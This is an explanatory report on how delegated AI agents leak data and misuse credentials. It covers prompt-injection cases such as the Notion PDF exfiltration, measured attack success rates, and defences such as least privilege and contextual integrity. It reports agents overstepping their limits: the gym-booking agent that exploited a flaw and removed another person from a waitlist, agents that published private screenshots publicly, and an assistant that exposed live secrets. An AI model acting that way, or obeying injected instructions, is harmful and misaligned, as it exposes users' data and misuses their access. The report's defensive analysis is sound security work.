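# Data Leaks and Credential Misuse by Delegated AI Agents: Threat Models and Defences

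## What a delegated agent holds and who could receive it

A delegated AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user, with access the user has given it. It may read mail, fill in forms, call other programs and pay for things. A third-party agent is one built or run by someone other than the user or the service it acts on. Such an agent creates two broad risks: data it can read may reach someone who should not have it, and its access may be used for a purpose the user never approved. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

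Many people will want more from an agent than that. Ana, for example, needs a flight to Lisbon for a conference. She asks a travel agent program, run by a company she found online, to book one for under 300 euros, and she gives it access to her mailbox, calendar and payment card.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a named tool with given arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found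 this pattern more often than any other.

For Ana's flight, the prompt starts with the travel company's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and her request. The model outputs a tool call to read her calendar for May, and the program runs it. Later calls read her mail about the conference, open an airline's search page, and finally make a payment. The program adds each result to the text that the model receives at the next step.

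That text is the model's context, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines as the whole input sequence for a single query. Anthropic's developer documentation lists what accumulates there: the system prompt, tool definitions, conversation history, and the inputs and outputs of every tool. All of this carries over from turn to turn, so by the time Ana's agent pays, one context holds words written by the travel company, Ana, everyone whose mail the agent opened, the airline and the tools' developers.

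Labels record where some of this text came from. According to Bolin, Codex gives each item in its initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these roles don't prevent the model from following instructions in text that should carry little weight. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Instructions in a stranger's email can therefore steer the agent as if Ana had typed them. This is known as indirect prompt injection.

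Ana's price limit, "under 300 euros", is text in the same context. When a long session approaches the maximum length, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The summary could therefore omit Ana's limit before the agent pays, so the limit is guaranteed only if something outside the model enforces it.

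### What the agent holds

Ana gives the agent personal data, such as her appointments, her correspondence and perhaps a passport scan in an old attachment. The rest of what she gives it is credentials. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, and an agent may hold several kinds at once.

| Credential | How it works | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that usually opens a whole account | Her frequent-flyer login |
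| API key | A fixed string that one program presents to another | The travel company's key to a flight-search service |
| Session cookie | A string that a website leaves in the browser after login, so that later requests need no password | An airline site where she is already logged in |
| OAuth token | A string that a service issues once the user consents, tied to a list of permissions | Access to her mailbox and calendar |
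| Card details | Number, expiry date and security code, enough for many online purchases | Payment for the ticket |

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a service receiving a fixed API key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. Some newer tokens also require the holder to prove control of a secret key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. But the agent itself holds that key legitimately and may still use it for the wrong thing. Ordinary OAuth permissions have a similar gap, since a permission to send mail does not specify to whom or about what.

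The mailbox needs particular care because it holds private data and can also serve as a credential for other accounts. Password-reset links and one-time login codes arrive there, so a program that can read Ana's mail can often get into accounts she never connected to the program.

### Who handles it

Ana's data and credentials may pass through several companies, though she probably thinks she is dealing with only one. The travel company runs the program and stores her tokens. It probably rents its model from a supplier, which receives the context. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes how its Copilot agent passes the full conversation history, including all earlier tool results, to the model on each call. After an agent built this way opens a calendar, it sends the contents to the supplier again at every later step, even when the step has nothing to do with the calendar.

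A company may also reach the supplier through an intermediary. Bolin notes that Codex can send its requests to any address that implements the same interface. A business can use this kind of flexibility to buy model access through a reseller or gateway, and everything in the context then passes through that intermediary's machines.

Tools add more parties who could receive what an agent holds. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that the agent's developer, its user or an outside developer can write them. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The company running the agent does not necessarily restrict what these tools do. In Codex, the sandbox that restricts file and network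 access covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

Websites and merchants come last in the chain. The airline needs Ana's name, date of birth and payment, and it also supplies text that enters the agent's context. Surapani and colleagues regard this double role as the root of the injection problem, because the agent has authority over an inbox or web page that outsiders can also write to.

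### Three kinds of harm

*Exfiltration* is the transfer of data to a party an attacker chose. For example, a stranger sends Ana an email with hidden instructions to forward her passport scan to the stranger's address, and her agent follows them while reading her mail for conference dates.

*Over-disclosure* means sharing more data than a task needs, whether or not anyone attacked the agent. For example, the agent might find a hospital appointment in Ana's calendar and write in the special requests box on the airline's form that she must be home by Thursday for it. This is over-disclosure even though no one tricked the agent and Ana intended the airline to receive some of her data.

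*Credential misuse* is the use of a valid credential for a purpose its owner did not authorise. The agent finds no flight under Ana's 300-euro limit and pays 420 euros with her card, which she never agreed to. The card works as it should, and the airline receives only the information it would have received from a correct booking.

The distinction between leaking and misusing is older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder separated the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. They defined "unauthorised" as contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. By that definition, the 420-euro ticket was unauthorised even though every technical check allowed it.

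A case from August 2026 comes close to pure misuse. An employee of an Australian AI company asked OpenClaw, an agent program running Anthropic's Claude model, to book a place in a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and took another person off a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recorded the next day that the user had not asked for the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. No attacker was involved, and the Directorate mentions no leaked data, but it does not state whose login the agent used or whether the gym has repaired the flaw. The case is credential misuse in the strict sense only if the agent used an account it validly held.

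Ana's hospital appointment is the reverse case, a leak without misuse. The agent used each credential for its purpose, checking dates in the calendar and booking through the airline's form. *DelegateGuard* (2026) shows why permissions alone cannot prevent this. It proves that a monitor cannot stop a leak to an authorised recipient outside the system if it ignores both the content and the quantity of what the agent sends. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a booking with the hospital note from one without it, so it must allow both or refuse both.

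The categories also combine. An agent that forwards a passport scan to a stranger has both leaked data and misused its mailbox access. If the leaked item is a credential, the recipient can then misuse it elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore treats the theft and replay of a bearer token as a separate threat from the manipulation of an agent that keeps its token. The distinction affects the remedy because cancelling a stolen token stops the thief, but a manipulated agent may repeat the misuse with a new token.

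### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of a trusted program misusing its authority, which Hardy calls "a nearly true story". The story is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so its maintainers had given it permission to write files there. The billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. This too was misuse without a leak, because no one learned anything from the file.

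Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the system, with no way to specify which authority to use for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The engineers added a command that let a program select between its two authorities, but then found applications that needed more than two.

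Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to hand over.

The compiler's licence was ambient authority, meaning power that a program has because of where it runs, without presenting a specific permission. *Confused Deputy*, a university lecture on a version of Hardy's story, attributes the problem to too much ambient authority. Ana's agent would have this authority if it worked inside her everyday browser. The browser automatically attaches her session cookies to requests, so the agent would be acting as Ana on every site where she is logged in, including her bank, even though she asked only for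 a flight.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper apply here. Under *least privilege*, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They write that this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, so it helps even when no one is hostile. Under this principle, Ana's agent would have access to only a few weeks of her calendar and the conference emails, and could make a single payment of up to 300 euros.

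This is harder to arrange for an agent than for a compiler. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. They would apply the principle to each of the following: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which recipient or amount the call specifies, how much data the call returns, and what a helper agent inherits. The six agencies give two everyday examples of breaking the principle, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

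*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks. The agencies describe a hypothetical customer-support agent with this weakness. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent relies on cached permissions and so goes on to call sensitive account functions. The gym's system also appears to have broken this rule. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the system's authorisation checks, and a service that properly checked each request would not let one customer's agent remove another customer.

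Complete mediation requires, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request", and agents make this requirement harder to meet. When Ana's agent asks the mail service to send a message, the service can verify that the request comes from her agent, but not whether Ana's words or a stranger's email led to it.

### Where an AI agent differs from Hardy's compiler

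Some agent failures match Hardy's case exactly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy using a set R of permitted (actor, resource) pairs. The failure occurs when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent accesses the resource for the user anyway. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access, provides them.

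The theft of Ana's passport scan does not fit that formula. Ana and her agent may both read her mailbox, so both pairs are in R. The sender of the email has no permission, but never logged in or made an ordinary request to the agent. The broader wording in *Delegation Without Trust* covers both cases because in each one the agent has the authority, but no one with a right to direct it intended this use.

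Surapani and colleagues name three differences from the older cases. The agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary by chance; authority is spread over people, companies and programs; and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. The first seems the most important. Hardy's compiler wrote to its two files from known places in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each write. In an agent, the model works out from prose at each step which tool to call, and so which authority to use, which leaves no fixed line of code to repair. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

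Sources disagree about how much of Hardy's remedy still applies. David C holds that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about capabilities. In a system built on them throughout, they write, untrusted content has no way to borrow unrelated authority, although they found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. The claim is limited to unrelated authority. Capabilities would keep a travel agent program out of Ana's bank, but if the task requires both reading her mail and sending messages, the agent holds both powers legitimately, and a persuasive email can still lead it to combine them. Training can make this rarer, as Surapani and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives no guarantee for any single call.

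### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for a delegated agent specifies who is hostile, what they control, what they want, and what the agent can reach. In Ana's booking, these differ considerably depending on where the problem starts.

| Who is hostile | What they control | What they want | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who emails Ana | The text of one message | Her passport scan | The mailbox, and any tool that sends data out |
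| The author of a tool | The tool's code and its description | Her logins or card details | Whatever the agent passes to the tool |
| An intermediary in front of the model | The context and the model's replies | Personal data, credentials or altered actions | Everything in the context, and every tool |
| A dishonest merchant | A web page and its prices | A purchase she did not want | The card |
| No one | Nothing | Nothing | The calendar, and the airline's form |

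The last row is easy to leave out because security analysis usually begins with an adversary, but both the gym case and the hospital note belong there. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are not malicious but are unreliable judges of what they are allowed to do, which covers such cases.

Ana has little influence over who is hostile or what they control, but she and the travel company decide what the agent can reach. David C suggests a blunt measure of that reach, which is the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In Ana's case, a stranger would have her whole mailbox, her calendar and a card with a limit far above 300 euros.

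## Data theft through instructions hidden in content

A stranger could get Ana's passport scan without her password by using indirect prompt injection to make her agent send the scan. The attacker's instructions can be in any content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page, a document or the output of a tool.

### Origin and neighbouring terms

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed an instruction inside a text it was meant to translate. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection. In that older flaw, a program builds a database command by joining its own text to a user's input, so the user can insert their own commands.

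Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection." Corrected database code blocks the attack every time, whereas training only makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, and an attacker can reword them without limit.

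In those early examples, the hostile text came in through the application's own input box. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described attackers who never use the application. They leave instructions where the application will probably retrieve them, then wait for someone else to use it. The researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built around GPT-4. They also described a risk close to Ana's situation, in which a personal assistant can read email, open personal data and send messages. They noted that the attacker needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

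OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines *direct* injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer. If Ana told the travel program to ignore its rules and reveal the company's private discount codes, that would be direct injection, and the company would be the victim. In indirect injection, Ana is the victim, and her request is ordinary.

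Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. It means persuading a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. Willison complains that application developers who confuse the two tend to ignore both, because they regard an embarrassing answer as the model supplier's problem.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions does not necessarily leak anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified the combination that makes theft possible. As an argument, it has four premises:

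1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent reads content that an attacker can write.
3. The agent can send data to a place where the attacker can collect it.
4. The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the content.

An attacker who controls some of the content an agent reads can, at least sometimes, make the agent send out private data. The "trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, all of which depend on how someone sets up the agent. The combination is dangerous because the model can follow instructions hidden in the content.

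Ana's agent meets every condition. Her mailbox alone supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can email her. Removing one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

*No private data.* Ana could type in the conference dates herself instead of giving the agent access to her mailbox and calendar. A hostile web page could then not steal her correspondence, but it could still steer the agent towards a bad purchase, because the agent has her card. Any version of the task also involves some private data, because the airline needs her name and date of birth.

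To read no untrusted content, the agent would have to avoid both strangers' emails and airline websites, but searching for flights consists largely of reading text that other people wrote. Limiting it to emails from the conference organiser would help, unless someone had taken over the organiser's account. Greshake and colleagues point out that an injection can persist across sessions if the agent copies it into its memory, so a session that opens only trusted files may still start with a stranger's instructions in its memory.

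One defence is to give the agent no way to send data out. It could still read everything and choose a flight, but Ana would have to book it. Hidden instructions might distort its recommendation, but they could not make it send out the passport scan. Willison counts any web request as a way out, including one that loads an image or a link that the user clicks, so a complete block is harder than it sounds. Even so, Willison says in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the way out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, and limits on outgoing traffic address it.

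If the model could reliably distinguish instructions from data, Ana could keep the mailbox, the web and the ability to send, and hidden instructions would be harmless text. This is the only change that would not make the agent less useful to her, which helps explain why AI developers put so much work into it.

The argument covers only theft by injection. An agent that meets none of these conditions in a dangerous way can still leak private data, for example by writing Ana's hospital appointment on an airline's form.

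### The Notion 3.0 agent

Notion is a program in which companies keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that can work through tasks on their own. Within days, the security research group CodeIntegrity demonstrated a theft that used all three parts of the trifecta.

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes the demonstration. The outsider controlled only the text of a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and contained hidden instructions. A user uploaded it and asked the agent for a summary. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, followed the instructions, collected client data from the workspace and sent it to a server the outsider controlled. Willison records that the data was a list of client companies and the revenue from each.

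The data left through the agent's web search feature, which accepted web addresses as well as search terms. An address can carry data to whoever runs the site. No one had broken an access rule, since the user was entitled to see the client list and the agent had permission to search the web.

Notion responded on 22 September, saying it had improved its detection of injections, including those in file attachments. It also began to require a user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious link or one that the model has generated, and administrators can turn off web access. Willison had suggested a narrower short-term fix, stopping the search feature from accepting web addresses. The approval step and the web switch restrict outgoing requests and don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Notion published no figure for how often its improved detection succeeds.

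That month, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." CodeIntegrity had shown that one attack could work against one product, but it had not shown how often such attacks succeed, which takes repeated trials to measure.

### The AgentDojo banking study

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, ran trials of this kind on models that have since been replaced. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents carry out everyday tasks while some of the data they read contains hostile text. Its banking section has 16 user tasks and 11 tools. Researchers had previously used it to test whether an attacker could obtain data held in a tool the attacker controlled. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues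 tested whether an attacker could obtain any data the agent had seen during its task, such as the customer's balance or address.

The researchers tested six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. They gave each model four versions of a hidden request to email the customer's data to an outsider. One version was for the password alone, two were for the password and one or two other items, and one was for data that didn't include the password.

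Attacks succeeded on average about 20% of the time on most models and about 40% of the time on Llama-4, but the rates varied widely between the four versions of the attack. Requests that did not ask for the password worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time, while requests for the password alone never worked on any model except Llama-4.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which probably taught the models to be cautious about passwords. They did not test this explanation, but the models' replies support it. Several models refused to give the password on security grounds but disclosed the balance and the city in the same reply. They recognised that passwords were too sensitive to share but did not notice that the instructions came from a stranger. Such caution would protect Ana's frequent-flyer password but probably not her travel dates or home address.

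It was also incomplete. When the request was for the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in three of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama-4 in two (12.5%). When it was for the password and two other items, most of the models disclosed the password at least sometimes, but GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. With so few tasks, part of this pattern may be chance.

The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and more often in tasks that involved looking up account information or handling authorisation, which resemble the theft itself. On the original 16 tasks, a program that scans tool results for injections and repetition of the user's request after each tool call had each stopped every attack, but no defence did so on all 48. Repetition lost most of its effect, and the scanner reduced the attack success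 rate to near zero only by making the agent considerably worse at its intended tasks.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist much stronger attacks. The most useful comparison comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, based on a public competition to find injections that work. The British and American government AI institutes and several AI developers helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 1,130 of these attacks, selected because they worked against many models. The attacks cover 28 scenarios, with goals that include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

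A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was 5.5%. Among other developers' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

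OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, narrowed the gap. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts failures by a factor of about 18. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the set Anthropic used, so the two sets differ in difficulty and Astra's 8.5% cannot be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on the external benchmark.

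Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported the result that drew most attention. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode an automated check, instead of the user, approves or blocks its actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

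None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded with OpenAI's automated review switched on, and 137 (19.03%) succeeded with full access. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test did not include the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

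Auto mode itself may have contributed little to this result. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, the models' own resistance accounts for nearly the whole result, and the test is too small to measure what auto mode added.

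Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from an earlier system card that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Opus 5 appears to have closed much of this gap. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Programming tests are still a poor guide to how well a travel agent program that reads mail and fills in airline forms would resist attacks.

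### What a success rate proves

Willison has long held that security should not be judged by the percentage of attacks blocked. In 2025 he wrote that a product that catches 95% of attacks earns "very much a failing grade", and he later said the same of 99%. A bridge builder can make up for weak iron by adding more of it, but an attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses and will find the 1% of attacks that work.

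If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

By the same formula, a true success rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes in 720 independent attempts about 5% of the time, so 0.4% is roughly the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for a score of zero. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of getting through. The Trajectory Labs result therefore rules out the 2025 success rates for attacks of this kind, but it does not rule out a rate of a few in a thousand.

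Even that limit is too low if the attempts were not independent, and ten runs of one scenario probably were not. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%.

Published results show how strongly successful attacks cluster. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan figures for one, ten and 100 attempts against an older Anthropic model, and the system card for Opus 5 allows similar comparisons. The table compares the observed rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

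| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, programming | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |

In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. The clearest example is a test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Only 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the success rate was about 7.6% in that one and zero in the rest. Someone whose agent works in the weak scenario therefore faces a much higher risk than the average, while an attacker gains little from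 extra attempts in the other scenarios.

An adaptive attacker breaks the independence assumption in the other direction by studying each failure and changing the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise as the attempts go on. An attack that works once is also likely to work on other users of the same agent. A test with fixed attacks measures neither effect, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". The Trajectory Labs attacks were only partly adaptive, because the testers had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than the models in the evaluation. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 in auto mode might do better.

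Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger in another respect. They let the attacker practise on the scenarios used for scoring and make up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt raises the risk of detection. The argument is fair for an attacker who is targeting Ana in particular and can send only a few emails before she or her mail provider notices.

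A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker does not care whose data they get. Anthropic acknowledges that one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read it and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims would be 200, whether or not the attempts were independent. That could make the attack worthwhile for a thief even if the risk to each user is tolerable.

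Claude Code's auto mode relies on automated checks to recognise attacks and dangerous actions. It leaves all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" in place: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The risk of data theft therefore remains whenever the checks miss something. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quoted the remark and wrote that he would love to believe it. He accepted that automated checks are better than asking people to approve every action, but he wanted more independent confirmation of how well they handle prompt injection, and doubted that they could recognise every harmful action that looks like routine work.

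Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first described it as a prompt injection, then corrected himself because the model had not followed any hidden instructions. The attack therefore does not contradict the 720 failed attempts, but it shows that a model that resists injection can still be attacked successfully. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone triggers them in the wrong way.

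## Agents that disclose too much without being attacked

An agent can leak data while doing what its user asked, with no hostile text in its context. Defences against injection do not help because there is no injection to detect. Preventing these leaks requires judging which data should go to whom, and the user rarely specifies that.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers often base that judgement on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy introduced by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in 2004. As Goel and Gurevych (2026) summarise it in *Capable but Careless*, privacy holds when information flows according to the norms of the context in which someone shared it. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the data is about), the type of data and the terms of sharing, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Changing any of these can turn an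 acceptable flow into a violation.

Ana's agent may give the airline her passport number, for example. The table changes one feature of that flow at a time.

| Feature | Acceptable flow | A change that breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's agent, booking for her | The conference organiser, who has the number for another reason |
| Recipient | The airline | A price-comparison site that sells no tickets |
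| Subject | Ana | A colleague whose passport scan is also in her mailbox |
| Type | Passport number | A medical appointment from her calendar |
| Terms | To issue the ticket and check her identity | To build a marketing profile |

The agent could properly mention the medical appointment to Ana's partner, or to the airline if she had asked for a wheelchair after treatment. Goel and Gurevych point out that a fixed list of sensitive data cannot express this, because the same item may be appropriate to share with one recipient but not another. The models in the 2025 banking study seem to have relied on something like a fixed list when they withheld a password but gave a stranger the account balance.

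Contextual integrity does not specify the norms. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that these norms vary between cultures, organisations and individual users. Most people would agree about Ana's medical appointment, but might disagree about whether her agent may tell a colleague that she is staying on in Lisbon for a holiday.

### The GitHub screenshots

The security company Glow published *PixelLeak* on 29 September 2026. Its researchers found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed on GitHub, a site where companies store and review code. The organisations, which Glow did not name, included a leading AI lab, one of the world's largest technology companies and a Fortune 500 travel company.

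In each case that Glow investigated, a developer had made an ordinary request for an agent to change the look of a program and provide screenshots, so that colleagues could compare the old and new versions. Colleagues review such changes on a GitHub page called a pull request. A person can add images to that page in a web browser, but the agents used GitHub's command-line tool, which handled only text. The agents therefore put the screenshots in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and linked to them from the private pull request.

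In terms of contextual integrity, the agents got the recipient wrong, because they published screenshots that only the reviewers were entitled to see. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

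Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5 and a private test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the project was private and that GitHub would not display images from it to the reviewers. It also treated a requirement to add no extra files to the project as fixed, and concluded that it had to host the screenshots elsewhere. Knowing that the project was private should have stopped the agent, but it used that fact only to work out why the images would not display. It could have asked the developer what to do. Glow calls this reasoning representative of many affected organisations, but does not report how many agents met the same obstacle and did ask, so we cannot calculate a leak rate from this case.

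The workaround also spread. At one software company, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill (a reusable set of instructions) to apply to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. At around a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, an agent had found gitshot and used it to make up for the missing feature.

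The leak was easy for companies to miss. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub organisation would not have found them. Images attached to a software release also do not appear in the repository's file list, so the repository can look empty. Glow warns that automated scanners for leaked secrets "read text, not pixels", so they would miss a customer's name in a screenshot.

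GitHub (2026) had added the missing feature on 1 September, four weeks before Glow published. Its command-line tool can now attach images and videos directly, and GitHub listed coding agents among the beneficiaries. The feature works only once developers install the new version, and it does not support GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves. The update also does not remove images that are already public or change saved skills that contain instructions to publish images. Glow began notifying the organisations on 9 September.

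### The missing configuration file

In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the variables on the computer, where programs often keep their passwords, and exposed live ones. The leak included passwords for production systems, which serve real customers, and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Udinmwen attributes such repetition to agents lacking institutional memory and disregarding past warnings.

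The agent's job included looking for a missing setting, but not collecting every value on the machine. The model's supplier may receive a password that an agent reads this way, along with the rest of the context, even if no outsider sees it. A credential vault is meant to prevent this by attaching secrets to approved requests outside the model.

### AgentDAM

These cases show that over-disclosure happens, but measuring how often requires giving every agent the same tasks. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this kind from Meta, published in March 2025, set 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a platform for software projects. Each task came with an invented conversation, email thread or note that held both the information the agent needed and private facts it did not. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's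 code, using a chat that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code and mentioned the absence.

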